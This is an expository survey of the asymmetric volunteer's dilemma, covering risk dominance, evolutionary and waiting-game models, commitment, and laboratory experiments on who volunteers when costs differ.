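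The sketch also covers one weak player among several equally strong ones. The equilibrium in which the weak player volunteers loses every comparison, so the theory discards it at first. But the theory must treat identical players identically, so it cannot pick one of the strong players to act. The only one-volunteer equilibrium that meets this requirement is the one where the weak player acts, and in Selten's sketch it returns as a candidate and becomes the final solution. At a lake with three identical swimmers and one non-swimmer, the non-swimmer would jump in. Hardly anyone would take this as a forecast, but it shows that Harsanyi and Selten's theory sometimes favours the player who differs from the others, even when that player is the weakest.

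Kawagoe and colleagues extend risk dominance to larger groups in another way, using Werner Güth's method of unilateral deviation stability. To compare two equilibria, they find the players who act differently in them, hold everyone else's action fixed, and match these players in two-player games. For each pair, they divide the product of the two players' losses from leaving the first equilibrium by the product of their losses from leaving the second. The first equilibrium risk-dominates the second if the product of these ratios exceeds 1.

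Comparing a strong-volunteer equilibrium with a weak-volunteer one in the volunteer's dilemma involves only one pair of players, because everyone else abstains in both. The figure is therefore the same as if the two volunteers were alone. It is 16 for ratios of 0.2 and 0.8, and 1.5 for 0.4 and 0.5. It is above 1 whenever the first player has the lower ratio, so every strong-volunteer equilibrium risk-dominates every weak-volunteer one, however large the group. With three swimmers and one non-swimmer, this method rules out the non-swimmer but leaves the three swimmers tied.

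Group size has no effect in this proof only because the proof assumes that the other players will abstain, which is questionable. In a large group, a player is unsure what each of the others will do. Suppose a strong player with a ratio of 0.4 thinks that each of the others will volunteer with probability 0.3. In a pair, the chance that nobody else acts is 70 per cent, so the strong player should volunteer. In a group of five, that chance is only 24 per cent, so the strong player should abstain.

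Diekmann makes the related criticism that Harsanyi and Selten's theory leaves no room for the diffusion of responsibility when players differ, because its choice of volunteer does not depend on the size of the group. In the experiments, risk dominance predicts behaviour better in pairs than in larger groups. The argument from shrinking errors is also weaker in larger groups. Kawagoe and colleagues say that nobody knows whether it still leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that the path can split when there are two or more identical strong players.

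### When the starting point decides

Risk dominance and focal points suit players who face a situation for the first time and have to reason about it. Players with a shared history can respond to what the others have been doing. He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, model this with one strong player and several equally weak ones. They treat each position in the game as a population in which a behaviour becomes more common if it earns more than the population's average, a process called replicator dynamics.

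He and colleagues find that two outcomes can be stable. In one, the strong player always volunteers and the weak players never do. In the other, the strong player never volunteers and the weak players randomise. The equilibrium in which every player randomises is unstable, and lies on the boundary between the initial behaviours that lead to each outcome. The researchers think the two stable outcomes could explain why queens police egg-laying in some species of social insects while workers do so in others. Initial behaviour may come from inheritance or early surroundings. For example, a spotted hyena's social rank depends on its mother's.

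In a pair, the percentages behind risk dominance also show how much the starting point matters. With costs of 20 and 80, both populations move directly towards the strong-volunteer equilibrium from 64 per cent of possible starting points, and directly towards the weak-volunteer equilibrium from 4 per cent. From the remaining 32 per cent, the result depends on which population adjusts faster. With costs of 40 and 50, the corresponding figures are 30, 20 and 50 per cent, so the starting point matters more when the players are nearly equal.

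In larger groups, the weak players' outcome is stable only when a fully mixed equilibrium can also exist. If four weak players each have a ratio of 0.5, the strong player's ratio must be at least about 0.4 for this. If it is lower, play moves to the strong-volunteer equilibrium from almost any starting point.

The weak players also provide the good less reliably. At least one of these four does so about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a strong volunteer always does.

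These results depend on the assumption that all the weak players change their behaviour together. If they could differ, one who happened to volunteer slightly more often would give the others a reason to volunteer less. This would give the first player a reason to volunteer more, until one weak player was volunteering alone. The strong player has no reason to act if someone else is sure to volunteer, however low its own cost, so the group could stay in this equilibrium even if the strong player had a very large advantage. The assumption is more plausible for workers in an insect colony than for bystanders or firms. Without it, the starting point matters even more than in He and colleagues' model.

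### A reliable volunteer

In He and colleagues' model, nothing disturbs a group that has settled on a volunteer. Myatt and Wallace add small disturbances, so the role can pass from one player to another. They work out who volunteers most of the time as the disturbances become very small. A player with relatively high costs can be the long-run volunteer if that player is "reliable" ("stable" in an earlier version of their paper).

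*Evolution in Teams* (Myatt and Wallace, 2003) describes the mechanism for projects that need two or more contributors. In each period, one randomly chosen player reconsiders what to do, knowing what the others are currently doing. That player's costs and benefits vary somewhat around their averages, and the player chooses the best action given their current values. This is nearly always the action that would be best if costs and benefits were at their averages. Occasionally, a contributor finds that the cost exceeds the benefit and quits, or an outsider finds contributing worthwhile for its own sake and joins without being needed.

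The same reasoning applies to a single volunteer. The role can pass to another player if the volunteer quits and that player steps in, or if that player volunteers needlessly and the original volunteer then stops. A one-volunteer equilibrium lasts until one of these happens, so the more likely of the two determines how long it survives.

Suppose the good is worth 100 on average to both players, and their average costs are 40 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 10. The weak player always values the good at 100, but the strong player's valuation varies enough that its net gain from volunteering has a standard deviation of 30.

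| Event | Average amount a shock must wipe out | Standard deviation | Shock needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong volunteer quits | Net gain of 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Weak player joins needlessly | Cost of 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Weak volunteer quits | Net gain of 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong player joins needlessly | Cost of 40 | 10 | 4 |

A shock of two standard deviations is enough to end the strong-volunteer equilibrium. If the shocks follow the normal distribution, as in Myatt and Wallace's model, this happens about once in every 44 times the strong player reconsiders. Ending the weak-volunteer equilibrium takes a shock of four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 times. In the long run, the weak player therefore nearly always volunteers, although its average cost of doing so is higher.

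Gradual adjustment makes the weak player the long-run volunteer here only because the strong player's interest in the good is so much more variable. If all the standard deviations in the example were 10, ending the strong-volunteer equilibrium would take a shock of five standard deviations, and ending the weak-volunteer one would take a shock of four. The strong player would then be the long-run volunteer, as risk dominance predicts.

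A large enough benefit can make up for this variability. Myatt and Wallace find that more efficient players provide the good when higher values go with lower costs. If the strong player in the example valued the good at 190 on average, its net gain would be 150, or five standard deviations, and it would again be the long-run volunteer.

Myatt and Wallace apply their model to open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone can use. An expert might be able to maintain a program with little effort but stop caring about it after changing jobs. A slower programmer who needs the program every day would have to work harder to maintain it but would be more reliable.

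Variable preferences can be an advantage when a project needs several people. *The evolution of collective action* finds that a team tends to succeed if its members can contribute more efficiently than anyone else, or if their preferences are the most idiosyncratic. This is probably because one person's effort achieves nothing alone in such projects, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Somebody has to start without an immediate reward, and people whose preferences vary widely are the most likely to do so. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player's effort is enough, so a group without a volunteer soon finds one, and it matters more whether that volunteer stays.

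However, a group can take a very long time to reach the long-run outcome. If every standard deviation in the example were half as large, it would take a shock of four standard deviations to end the strong-volunteer equilibrium and one of eight to end the weak-volunteer equilibrium. A shock of eight standard deviations happens about once in 1.6 quadrillion times. A group that began with the weak player volunteering would in practice never change, and one that began with the strong player would probably keep that volunteer through thousands of reconsiderations. Myatt and Wallace's prediction is sharpest when disturbances are tiny, but the smaller they are, the longer the group keeps its first volunteer. For a group with a limited life, who volunteers first may therefore matter more than who is more reliable. Strangers at a lake have no previous volunteer and don't know who is reliable, so they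 can best predict who will jump in from the visible difference in their costs.

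## How waiting and commitment shift the burden

The bystanders at the lake don't have to choose at the same moment. Each can watch the others and jump in later, or make it clear from the start that somebody else will have to go. Once players can respond to each other's moves, timing also affects who volunteers, and can matter more than costs.

### Taking turns

The earlier pair, with costs of 20 and 80 and a good worth 100, could instead move one after the other, with the second player seeing what the first has done. Game theorists solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. If the first player has abstained, the second gets nothing by abstaining too, so it volunteers. The first player can foresee this, so it abstains.

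| First to move | Volunteer | Strong player gets | Weak player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player | Weak player | 100 | 20 |
| Weak player | Strong player | 80 | 100 |

The second player volunteers as long as the good is worth more to it than the cost of volunteering, however high that cost is. In a larger group that moves in a fixed order, everyone abstains except the last player, who volunteers because nobody else is left to do it.

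Moving first saves a player its own cost of volunteering, which is 80 for the weak player and 20 for the strong one. If they could bid money for the first move, the weak player would outbid the strong one, who would then volunteer.

The first move is an advantage only if it is visible and final. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) separates games in which players observe each other's behaviour from games in which they do not. When the second player cannot see the first move, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously, even if one acts earlier. If the first player abstains but can still change its mind, the second can also abstain and wait to see who gives way. Bystanders at a lake are usually in this position, because one who stays on the bank can still jump in a minute later.

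### Waiting for someone else

Game theorists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Any player can act at any time, each hopes that another will act first, and delay hurts them all. In 1993, Weesie analysed such a game for players who know each other's costs and benefits. The player with the lowest cost volunteers without delay, according to the summary of Weesie's result in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013).

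This is closer to common sense than the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but it isn't obvious why the strong player should give way. In *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) show that without a final date, any player can still be the only volunteer, as in the simultaneous game, and that player volunteers immediately.

The waiting game has a single answer if the good becomes worthless after a fixed date. Suppose two flatmates have a filthy kitchen and 100 days left on their lease. A clean kitchen is worth 10 a day to each of them, and one cleaning would last until they leave. Cleaning would cost the strong player 20 and the weak player 60. The strong player needs two days of benefit to recover the cost, so would clean on day 98 at the latest. The weak player needs six days, so would never clean after day 94.

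From day 94 the strong player therefore knows that no help is coming, and would clean at once. The weak player expects this. Waiting costs it 10 a day and cleaning costs it 60, so from day 88 it would rather wait for day 94 than clean. The strong player can then expect no help from day 88 either, and would clean on that day. This gives the weak player a reason to wait from day 82, and the same reasoning applies in six-day steps back to the start of the lease, so the strong player cleans on the first day.

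In general, the volunteer is the player for whom the job stays worthwhile longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski calculate this last worthwhile date as

T − (1/d) × ln(B/(B − 1)),

where T is the date when the player stops benefiting and d is the rate at which it discounts the future. B is the ratio of benefit, net of any running costs, to the initial cost, calculated as if the benefit lasted for ever.

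If the players differ only in their costs, the strong player has the latest date. But a long stay can outweigh a low cost. If the flatmate with the cost of 20 were moving out on day 50, they would find cleaning worthwhile only until day 48. The other flatmate would have to clean, despite having a higher cost ratio (0.06 against 0.04). For the same reason, Bilodeau and Slivinski expect professors close to retirement to be less likely than their junior colleagues to volunteer as head of department.

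They also conclude that the most impatient player volunteers, other things being equal, but their formula implies this only if B stays the same. If two flatmates have the same daily benefit and the same cost, the impatient one cares less about the later days and so has a lower B. The last date on which cleaning is worthwhile comes slightly earlier for the impatient flatmate, so the patient one does the cleaning.

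The backward argument works only if there is a final date, everyone knows the costs, and part of the cost falls at the start. If cleaning had only a small daily cost, it would be worthwhile for both flatmates until the last day, and neither could rule the other out any earlier. Bilodeau and Slivinski argue that even without a final date, the strong player still stands out as the volunteer, because the result holds for any finite period, however long.

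To reason their way to this prediction with 100 days left, the flatmates must follow about sixteen steps, and each must trust the other to follow them too. *Volunteering a Public Service* (Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman) tested the prediction in an experiment, and the subjects did not treat it as the obvious way to play.

### When players randomise how long to wait

Without a final date, there is another equilibrium in which both players choose at random when to volunteer, and the paradox of the simultaneous game returns. A player is willing to wait a little longer only if the chance that the other will act makes up for the delay. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, calculates that the other player must volunteer at a rate of d(U − K)/K. Suppose the cost ratio is 0.2 for the strong player and 0.8 for the weak player, and both discount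 the future at 10 per cent a year. The weak player must then volunteer at a rate of 0.4 a year and the strong player at a rate of 0.025. The weak player volunteers first 94 per cent of the time, after an average wait of more than two years.

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon find in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that this equilibrium disappears if the players get different payoffs from giving in and their payoffs while waiting vary randomly, even slightly. Only equilibria in which nobody randomises remain, but this alone doesn't tell us who volunteers.

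In Kambe's model, each player may be unable to volunteer, perhaps because a relative is ill, and cannot prove it. This possibility makes the equilibrium unique. If each player in the pair above has a 5 per cent chance of being unable, the strong player volunteers at the start with a probability of 94 per cent, almost the highest possible. The paradox occurs only in the few remaining cases, when the players start waiting and the strong player gives in at the lower rate.

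A larger group can make the strong player more likely to act. With three players whose ratios are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the strong player volunteers 9 per cent of the time if all three randomise in the simultaneous game. In Kambe's waiting game it volunteers at once whenever it can, provided that the weak players are alike and the strong player is no more likely than they are to be unable to volunteer. At the same discount rate, the strong player would wait only if the weak players volunteered at a combined rate above 0.23 a year, and if left to themselves they would volunteer at a combined rate of 0.2.

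### When costs are private

Players often don't know each other's costs. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied a waiting game in which everyone values the good equally but knows only their own cost of providing it. As Bilodeau and Slivinski describe the result, the game has an equilibrium in which players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first, even if nobody knows in advance who that is.

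The drawback for the group is delay. Suppose two players' ratios are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both discount at 10 per cent a year. If both follow the same rule, a player with a ratio of 0.2 waits about three months before volunteering, one with a ratio of 0.5 waits about three years, and one with a ratio of 0.8 waits about 24 years.

The strong player may not volunteer first if the others misjudge its costs. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, lets people hold different beliefs about each player, and adds a very distant deadline or a tiny chance that a player can never give in. The player whom others expect to give in more readily then does so almost immediately, even if its true cost is higher than its rival's. A player can therefore gain by seeming to have high costs. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war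 of attrition*, studies a version with a deadline and finds that uncertainty about a player also tends to help that player hold out.

*Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* finds that players may even want to avoid learning their own costs in a waiting game where a random draw may pick the volunteer after a time limit. A likely reason is that players who learn their cost is low have less incentive to hold out.

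All these models assume that everyone would rather leave the job to somebody else, but some people would not. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave groups 30 seconds for any member to give up one or four dollars to help an unlucky member. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. Lower costs do not explain these early offers, because volunteering cost everyone in the group the same amount.

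### Refusing in advance

A player can also try to escape the burden by giving up its means to volunteer. In the example of the two farms below the leaking dam, a flood would cost each farm 100, and the repair would cost the upper farm 30 and the lower farm 60. Suppose the lower farmer, the weak player, lends out the farm's only digger for the season, and the upper farmer sees it leave. The repair would now cost the lower farm 110, more than the flood would. The upper farmer knows that nobody else will mend the dam, and so pays 30 to avoid losing 100.

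The upper farmer could do the same by giving up the equipment first, and the lower farm would then have to pay 60. If both do it before either learns of the other's decision, the dam fails.

| Who gives up the means of repair | Upper farm loses | Lower farm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower farm only | 30 | 0 |
| Upper farm only | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The refusal is credible only if volunteering would cost the player more than going without the good. The lower farm has to add more than 40 to its cost, and the upper farm more than 70. When the benefits are equal, the weak player needs to add less and saves more if it succeeds. Commitment, like bidding for the first move, therefore tends to leave the burden with the strong player, unless the strong player commits first.

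An announcement alone does not shift the burden. If the lower farmer says "I won't repair it" but keeps the digger, the upper farmer can reason that a neighbour facing a loss of 100 will pay 60 in the end. The same is true if the lower farmer gives up the digger but can get it back for 20, because the repair then costs 80 in all, which is still less than the loss. An AI company's statement that it will not hold back unless its rivals do is also only an announcement. A contract with ruinous penalties for late delivery would be more convincing, if the rivals knew about it and the customer would not waive the penalties.

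Kambe's model shows that a refusal doesn't have to convince the other player completely. Suppose the ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, and the weak player has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to volunteer. By Kambe's formulas, the weak player becomes the one who may volunteer at the start once the strong player's own chance of being unable is above 14 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, the weak player volunteers at the start with a probability of 70 per cent. With ratios of 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold rises from 14 to 83 per cent. So a little doubt can shift the burden between players who are nearly equal, but hardly ever when one has a large advantage.

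Commitment is also risky for the player who makes it, because that player can no longer step in and do the job. After lending out the digger, the lower farmer loses 100 if the upper farmer falls ill or refuses out of anger. Lending it out is a better bet than paying 60 for the repair only if the upper farmer is more than 40 per cent likely to act.

Anger is a real possibility. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which two people contributed money to a public good in turn. The second sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest. As a result, first contributors gave more, and the predicted advantage of moving first did not appear. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players could choose when to contribute, and they avoided the order in which the person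 who valued the good more committed early to a low contribution. But a contributor can punish by giving slightly less, whereas the upper farmer can punish only by letting the dam fail, and would lose 70.

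## What people do when their costs differ

In most two-player experiments, the strong player usually volunteers and the weak player usually abstains, much as in the strong-volunteer equilibrium. Results are less consistent in larger groups, and in some of these groups the weak players volunteered more often than the strong one.

### Two players

In an early test, Diekmann recruited 328 students in the University of Mannheim cafeteria and gave each a questionnaire describing one version of the game. The good was worth 100 points, or 10 Deutschmarks (about six dollars). He excluded 27 students who misunderstood the payoffs, and the other 301 each made one choice in one role. Diekmann didn't match them with real co-players, and Kawagoe and colleagues point out that he doesn't report how he determined each game's outcome.

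| Costs (strong, weak) | Strong players who volunteered | Mixed equilibrium | Weak players who volunteered | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50 | 67% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 10, 50 | 95% | 50% | 19% | 90% |
| 20, 80 | 84% | 20% | 7% | 80% |

The mixed equilibrium is furthest from observed behaviour in the last row. It predicts that 80 per cent of the strong players and 20 per cent of the weak players will abstain, but 16 per cent of the strong players and 93 per cent of the weak players did.

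Diekmann also tested whether a player's own cost matters. When both players had a cost of 50, 61 per cent volunteered. When one player's cost fell to 40 and then to 10, the share who volunteered in that role rose to 67 and then 95 per cent. Among those whose partner's cost fell while their own stayed at 50, the share dropped to 45 and then 19 per cent. In the mixed equilibrium, the first share would have stayed at 50 per cent and the second would have risen. So if somebody leaves a rescue board that only a swimmer can use, we should expect the swimmer to go in more often and the non-swimmer less often, as common sense suggests.

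Yet if Diekmann had paired his subjects at random, nobody would have volunteered in about 18, 4 and 14 per cent of pairs in the three games, close to the 20, 5 and 16 per cent expected in the mixed equilibrium. The main difference is in who volunteers. With costs of 20 and 80, the strong player would have acted alone in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent in the mixed equilibrium.

Healy and Pate had 144 students at Loyola Marymount University play 24 rounds in real groups, with new partners each time. The good was worth a dollar, and volunteering cost each player either 20 or 60 cents, with the cost redrawn every round. Half of the subjects knew every group member's cost, and the other half knew only their own.

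Healy and Pate found that, among subjects who knew the costs, low-cost players volunteered much more often than high-cost players. In pairs with unequal costs, the rates were 91.9 and 15.7 per cent. In groups of six with three players of each kind, they were 53.2 and 6.5 per cent. In their summary, Healy and Pate make the difference look larger by comparing the low-cost rate in pairs, 91.9 per cent, with the high-cost rate in groups of six, 6.5 per cent.

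People in the pairs responded to their partner's cost as well as their own. Subjects with a cost of 20 cents volunteered 51 per cent of the time when their partner's cost was also 20, and 92 per cent of the time when it was 60. At these rates, a pair with two low costs fails to get the good about 24 per cent of the time, and a pair with one low and one high cost only about 7 per cent. Raising one player's cost therefore helped the pair, because it made it clear who should act.

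Hiding each player's cost from the other removed much of this advantage. In unequal pairs, 77 per cent of low-cost players and 38 per cent of high-cost players then volunteered. At these rates, nobody would act in about 15 per cent of such pairs and both would act in 29 per cent. Both kinds of failure are about twice as common as when the players know each other's costs.

### Larger groups

In Diekmann's five-player game, where volunteering cost the strong player 40 and each of the four weak players 50, the order reversed, and weak players volunteered more often (56 per cent) than strong ones (30 per cent). The fully mixed equilibrium predicts the same order but much lower rates, 20 per cent for weak players and 0.6 per cent for strong ones. A group that volunteered at the observed rates would have two or three volunteers on average and would go without the good only about 3 per cent of the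 time.

Diekmann suspected that the 56 per cent was a fluke. It came from 27 people, and none of his three earlier experiments with equal players had produced a rate that high. The same 27 people behaved normally in the prisoner's dilemmas that followed, so they don't seem to have been unusually cooperative. He concluded that only a replication could settle the matter.

Przepiorka and Diekmann later ran a similar game in Zurich with 252 students. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay to punish the thief and recover everybody's money. This cost the strong victim 25 units and each weak victim 35. In the control groups, it cost every victim 25.

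| | Two victims | Five victims |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim, equal costs | 47% | 24% |
| Strong victim, unequal costs | 88% | 73% |

The strong victim had the same cost as the victims in the control groups, and the other victims had higher costs. Even so, the groups with unequal costs recovered their money more often, and the weak victims hardly ever paid. In an earlier experiment, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) found that unequal punishment costs lead groups to leave punishing to their strongest member.

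This is not quite the replication Diekmann wanted, because the strong player's advantage was larger. The cost ratios were 0.5 for the strong player and 0.7 for the weak players, compared with 0.4 and 0.5 in Mannheim. With four weak players at 0.7, a fully mixed equilibrium exists only if the strong player's ratio is above 0.62, so this game had none. Diekmann's game just allowed one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

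The subjects in Zurich also had practice, since they played 15 rounds before the rules changed. In groups with five victims, the strong player's rate rose over those rounds. In the last five it was 84 per cent, against 90 per cent with two victims, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that people in a larger group need longer to notice that one member has a lower cost. But they looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and describe it as first evidence that needs further tests. Even in the last five rounds, the larger groups were less likely to have exactly one volunteer.

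People can also learn from experience to abstain. After each round, Healy and Pate told subjects only whether somebody had provided the good. Those who had abstained and received it anyway were about 7 per cent less likely to volunteer in the next round.

In Healy and Pate's groups of six, three players had low costs and three had high costs, so the difference in costs could not determine which of the low-cost players should volunteer. Low-cost players volunteered 53.2 per cent of the time and high-cost players 6.5 per cent. These rates are close to the 55 and zero per cent predicted by the equilibrium in which only the low-cost players randomise. People may therefore use a difference in costs to decide who is excused, and then face the ordinary volunteer's dilemma among those who remain.

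### Does a wide gap explain who acts?

Kawagoe and colleagues ran nine games at Chuo University in Tokyo, and their subjects played each game only once. Volunteering always cost a strong player 200 yen and a weak player 400. The researchers varied the group size and what the good was worth to each player. In one two-player game 87 per cent of strong players volunteered, and in another only 33 per cent did.

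An obvious explanation is that the strong player acts when its advantage is large. We can test this by listing the cost ratios in all the two-player games described so far, ordered by the gap between the players' costs.

| Experiment | Strong ratio | Weak ratio | Gap | Strong players who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawagoe and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 80% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 33% |
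| Diekmann | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Kawagoe and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Diekmann | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 95% |
| Healy and Pate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 92% |
| Diekmann | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 84% |

When the gap was 0.2 or more, at least 84 per cent of strong players volunteered in every experiment. At the narrowest gap in the table, 80 per cent still volunteered, and the lowest rate came at a slightly wider gap.

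In the three games with narrow gaps, the strong player's own ratio fits the results better. The rate was 80 per cent at a ratio of 0.33, 67 per cent at 0.40 and 33 per cent at 0.57. A player who has no idea what the other will do might assume a 50 per cent chance that the other volunteers, in which case volunteering is worthwhile only if the player's own ratio is below 0.5. With ratios of 0.57 and 0.67, both players should abstain by this reasoning, and both did in 6 of the 15 pairs that played this game. The strong player was stronger only by comparison, since its cost of volunteering was more than half of what the good was worth to it.

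The players may also have disagreed about which of them should volunteer, given their differences. In the game with the 33 per cent rate, the strong player had the lower cost but the weak player had more to gain from the good (600 yen against 350). Some may have thought that the player with more to gain should pay. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weak player also had more to gain in the game where 80 per cent of strong players volunteered. Each percentage comes from 15 pairs, so the difference between 12 volunteers and 5 is suggestive but not precise.

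### Errors that depend on their cost

Kawagoe and colleagues then compared several models of behaviour, using both Diekmann's data and their own. Quantal response equilibrium fitted best. In this model, a player volunteers with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−G/μ)),

where G is the average payoff from volunteering minus the average payoff from abstaining, and μ measures how prone people are to error. If μ is very large, everyone in effect tosses a coin. If it is very small, everyone almost always picks the better option. Each player's G depends on how often the others volunteer, so the probabilities have to be consistent with each other.

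A μ of about 33 points fit Diekmann's data best. With costs of 20 and 80, the model then predicts that strong players volunteer 89 per cent of the time and weak players 11 per cent. Diekmann observed 84 per cent for strong players and 7 per cent for weak ones. We can check the predicted rate for strong players using the predicted rate for weak players. If the weak player volunteers 11 per cent of the time, abstaining gives the strong player 11 points on average and volunteering gives 80, so G is 69 and the formula gives 0.89.

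The model predicts behavior well in pairs because players rarely make errors that would lose them a lot. A strong player with a large advantage would lose a lot by abstaining, so they seldom do it. When the players are nearly equal, neither option is much better than the other, so their choices are close to random.

One rival was a model of inequality aversion, in which players dislike getting more or less than others. Another was level-k reasoning, in which a level-1 player treats everyone else's choice as a coin toss and a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1. The researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower, and so better, when a model fits the data closely with few adjustable numbers.

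| Model | Score on Diekmann's data | Score on Kawagoe and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 254 | 407 |
| Inequality aversion | 256 | 410 |
| Level 1 | 288 | 414 |
| Level 2 | 318 | 423 |
| Fully mixed equilibrium | 561 | 475 |

Quantal response performed only slightly better than inequality aversion. Both models include the same kind of error, and the inequality model becomes quantal response when nobody minds inequality. The comparison therefore shows that a dislike of unequal payoffs adds almost nothing to the explanation. The fully mixed equilibrium was at a disadvantage because it was the only model that didn't allow for error.

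Quantal response is the best of the five models, but it doesn't predict every game well. The next table compares it with the fully mixed equilibrium in all nine of Kawagoe and colleagues' games. Each cell gives the percentage of strong players who volunteer, then the percentage of weak players who do.

| Players | Cost ratios (strong, weak) | Observed | Fully mixed | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
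| 1 strong, 1 weak | 0.33, 0.40 | 80, 40 | 60, 67 | 59, 51 |
| 1 strong, 1 weak | 0.33, 0.67 | 87, 13 | 33, 67 | 70, 30 |
| 1 strong, 1 weak | 0.57, 0.67 | 33, 47 | 33, 43 | 51, 40 |
| 1 strong, 2 weak | 0.20, 0.22 | 33, 54 | 50, 55 | 54, 51 |
| 1 strong, 2 weak | 0.20, 0.40 | 75, 38 | 11, 55 | 77, 29 |
| 1 strong, 2 weak | 0.33, 0.40 | 33, 46 | 31, 42 | 52, 40 |
| 2 strong, 1 weak | 0.20, 0.22 | 50, 62 | 53, 58 | 54, 49 |
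| 2 strong, 1 weak | 0.20, 0.40 | 54, 23 | 37, 68 | 59, 29 |
| 2 strong, 1 weak | 0.33, 0.40 | 45, 50 | 37, 47 | 49, 37 |

Quantal response predicts that strong players volunteer more than weak players in every game. In five of the nine games, the weak players volunteered more, and in all five the fully mixed equilibrium is closer to the observed rates. The fully mixed equilibrium's poor overall score comes mainly from the games where the weak player's ratio was twice the strong player's. Quantal response also gets the order wrong in Diekmann's group of five. With μ at 33, it implies rates of about 38 per cent for the strong player and 30 per cent for each weak player, but Diekmann observed 30 and 56 per cent.

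The paradox of the mixed equilibrium may therefore hold, at least weakly, when players are nearly equal. The evidence is weak because, with 10 to 15 groups in each game, chance could easily have produced any one of the five reversals in Tokyo. It is safer to conclude that a small advantage doesn't make the strong player reliably more likely to act, especially in groups of three or more.

Risk dominance also fails to explain why behaviour varies between games, because it selects the strong player as the volunteer in all nine, whatever the size of the advantage. The strong player was the only volunteer in 73 per cent of groups in the second game of the table but in 8 per cent in the fourth.

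People may also pay little attention to small differences in cost. In Hillenbrand and Winter's (2017) *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, 438 people in Bonn played the game once, for a good worth 10 euros. The average volunteering rate was 53 per cent when volunteering cost 4 euros and 51 per cent when it cost 5 euros, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone in a group had the same cost, so the result doesn't show who would volunteer in an unequal group. The predicted difference was also small enough to be hard to detect. In the mixed equilibrium for a group of three, the volunteering rate falls only from about 37 to 29 per cent when the cost rises from 4 to 5 euros.

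Hillenbrand and Winter also observed directly whether people randomise. Each subject filled a virtual urn with 100 balls and volunteered if the computer drew a blue one. About 45 per cent made their choice certain by using all blue balls or none. The rest randomised, but only 7 per cent of all subjects came within five percentage points of the equilibrium probability.

Their subjects' beliefs are harder to reconcile with any of these theories. Subjects who thought nobody else would act volunteered less, although they had the most reason to volunteer. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that many people are willing to contribute only if they expect others to contribute too, even in a game where a second volunteer adds nothing.

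### Taking turns

When the same people play repeatedly, they can share the burden over time. *Take one for the team!* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2016) reports two experiments with small groups. Groups with equal costs took turns, while in groups with unequal costs the lowest-cost member did most of the volunteering.

Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, repeated the comparison at Utrecht University with groups of three who stayed together for 48 rounds. The good was worth 80 cents to each player. Volunteering cost the strong player 30 cents and each weak player 50. Average payoffs per round depend on the pattern a group settles into.

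| Pattern | Strong player | Each weak player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player always volunteers | 50 | 80 | 210 |
| All three take turns | 70 | 63 | 197 |

Taking turns costs the group 13 cents a round but gives the strong player 20 cents more. A strong player who wanted to share the burden could stop volunteering and wait for the others to step in, but nobody might volunteer for a few rounds.

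The researchers measured how much of the time each group kept to a pattern, counting only runs of at least three rounds. In a second study, one player either had a higher cost than the others (60 cents against 50) or differed only in the colour of a box on the screen. They also compared fixed roles with roles that the computer redrew every round.

| What sets one player apart | Roles | That player volunteers alone | All three take turns |
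|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fixed | – | 34% |
| Lower cost | Fixed | 30% | 7% |
| Lower cost | Redrawn each round | 54% | 1% |
| Colour only | Fixed | 0% | 42% |
| Colour only | Redrawn each round | 18% | 25% |
| Higher cost | Fixed | 1% | 32% |
| Higher cost | Redrawn each round | 2% | 27% |

The colour condition helps to separate two explanations of why the strong player acts. A player with a lower cost stands out, but also loses less by volunteering. If standing out were enough, the player with the different colour should have become the regular volunteer, but this never happened with fixed roles. When roles were redrawn, relying on the player with the different colour would have spread the burden evenly by chance, yet groups did this in only 18 per cent of rounds. Przepiorka and colleagues suspect that the random colour confused people more than it helped them.

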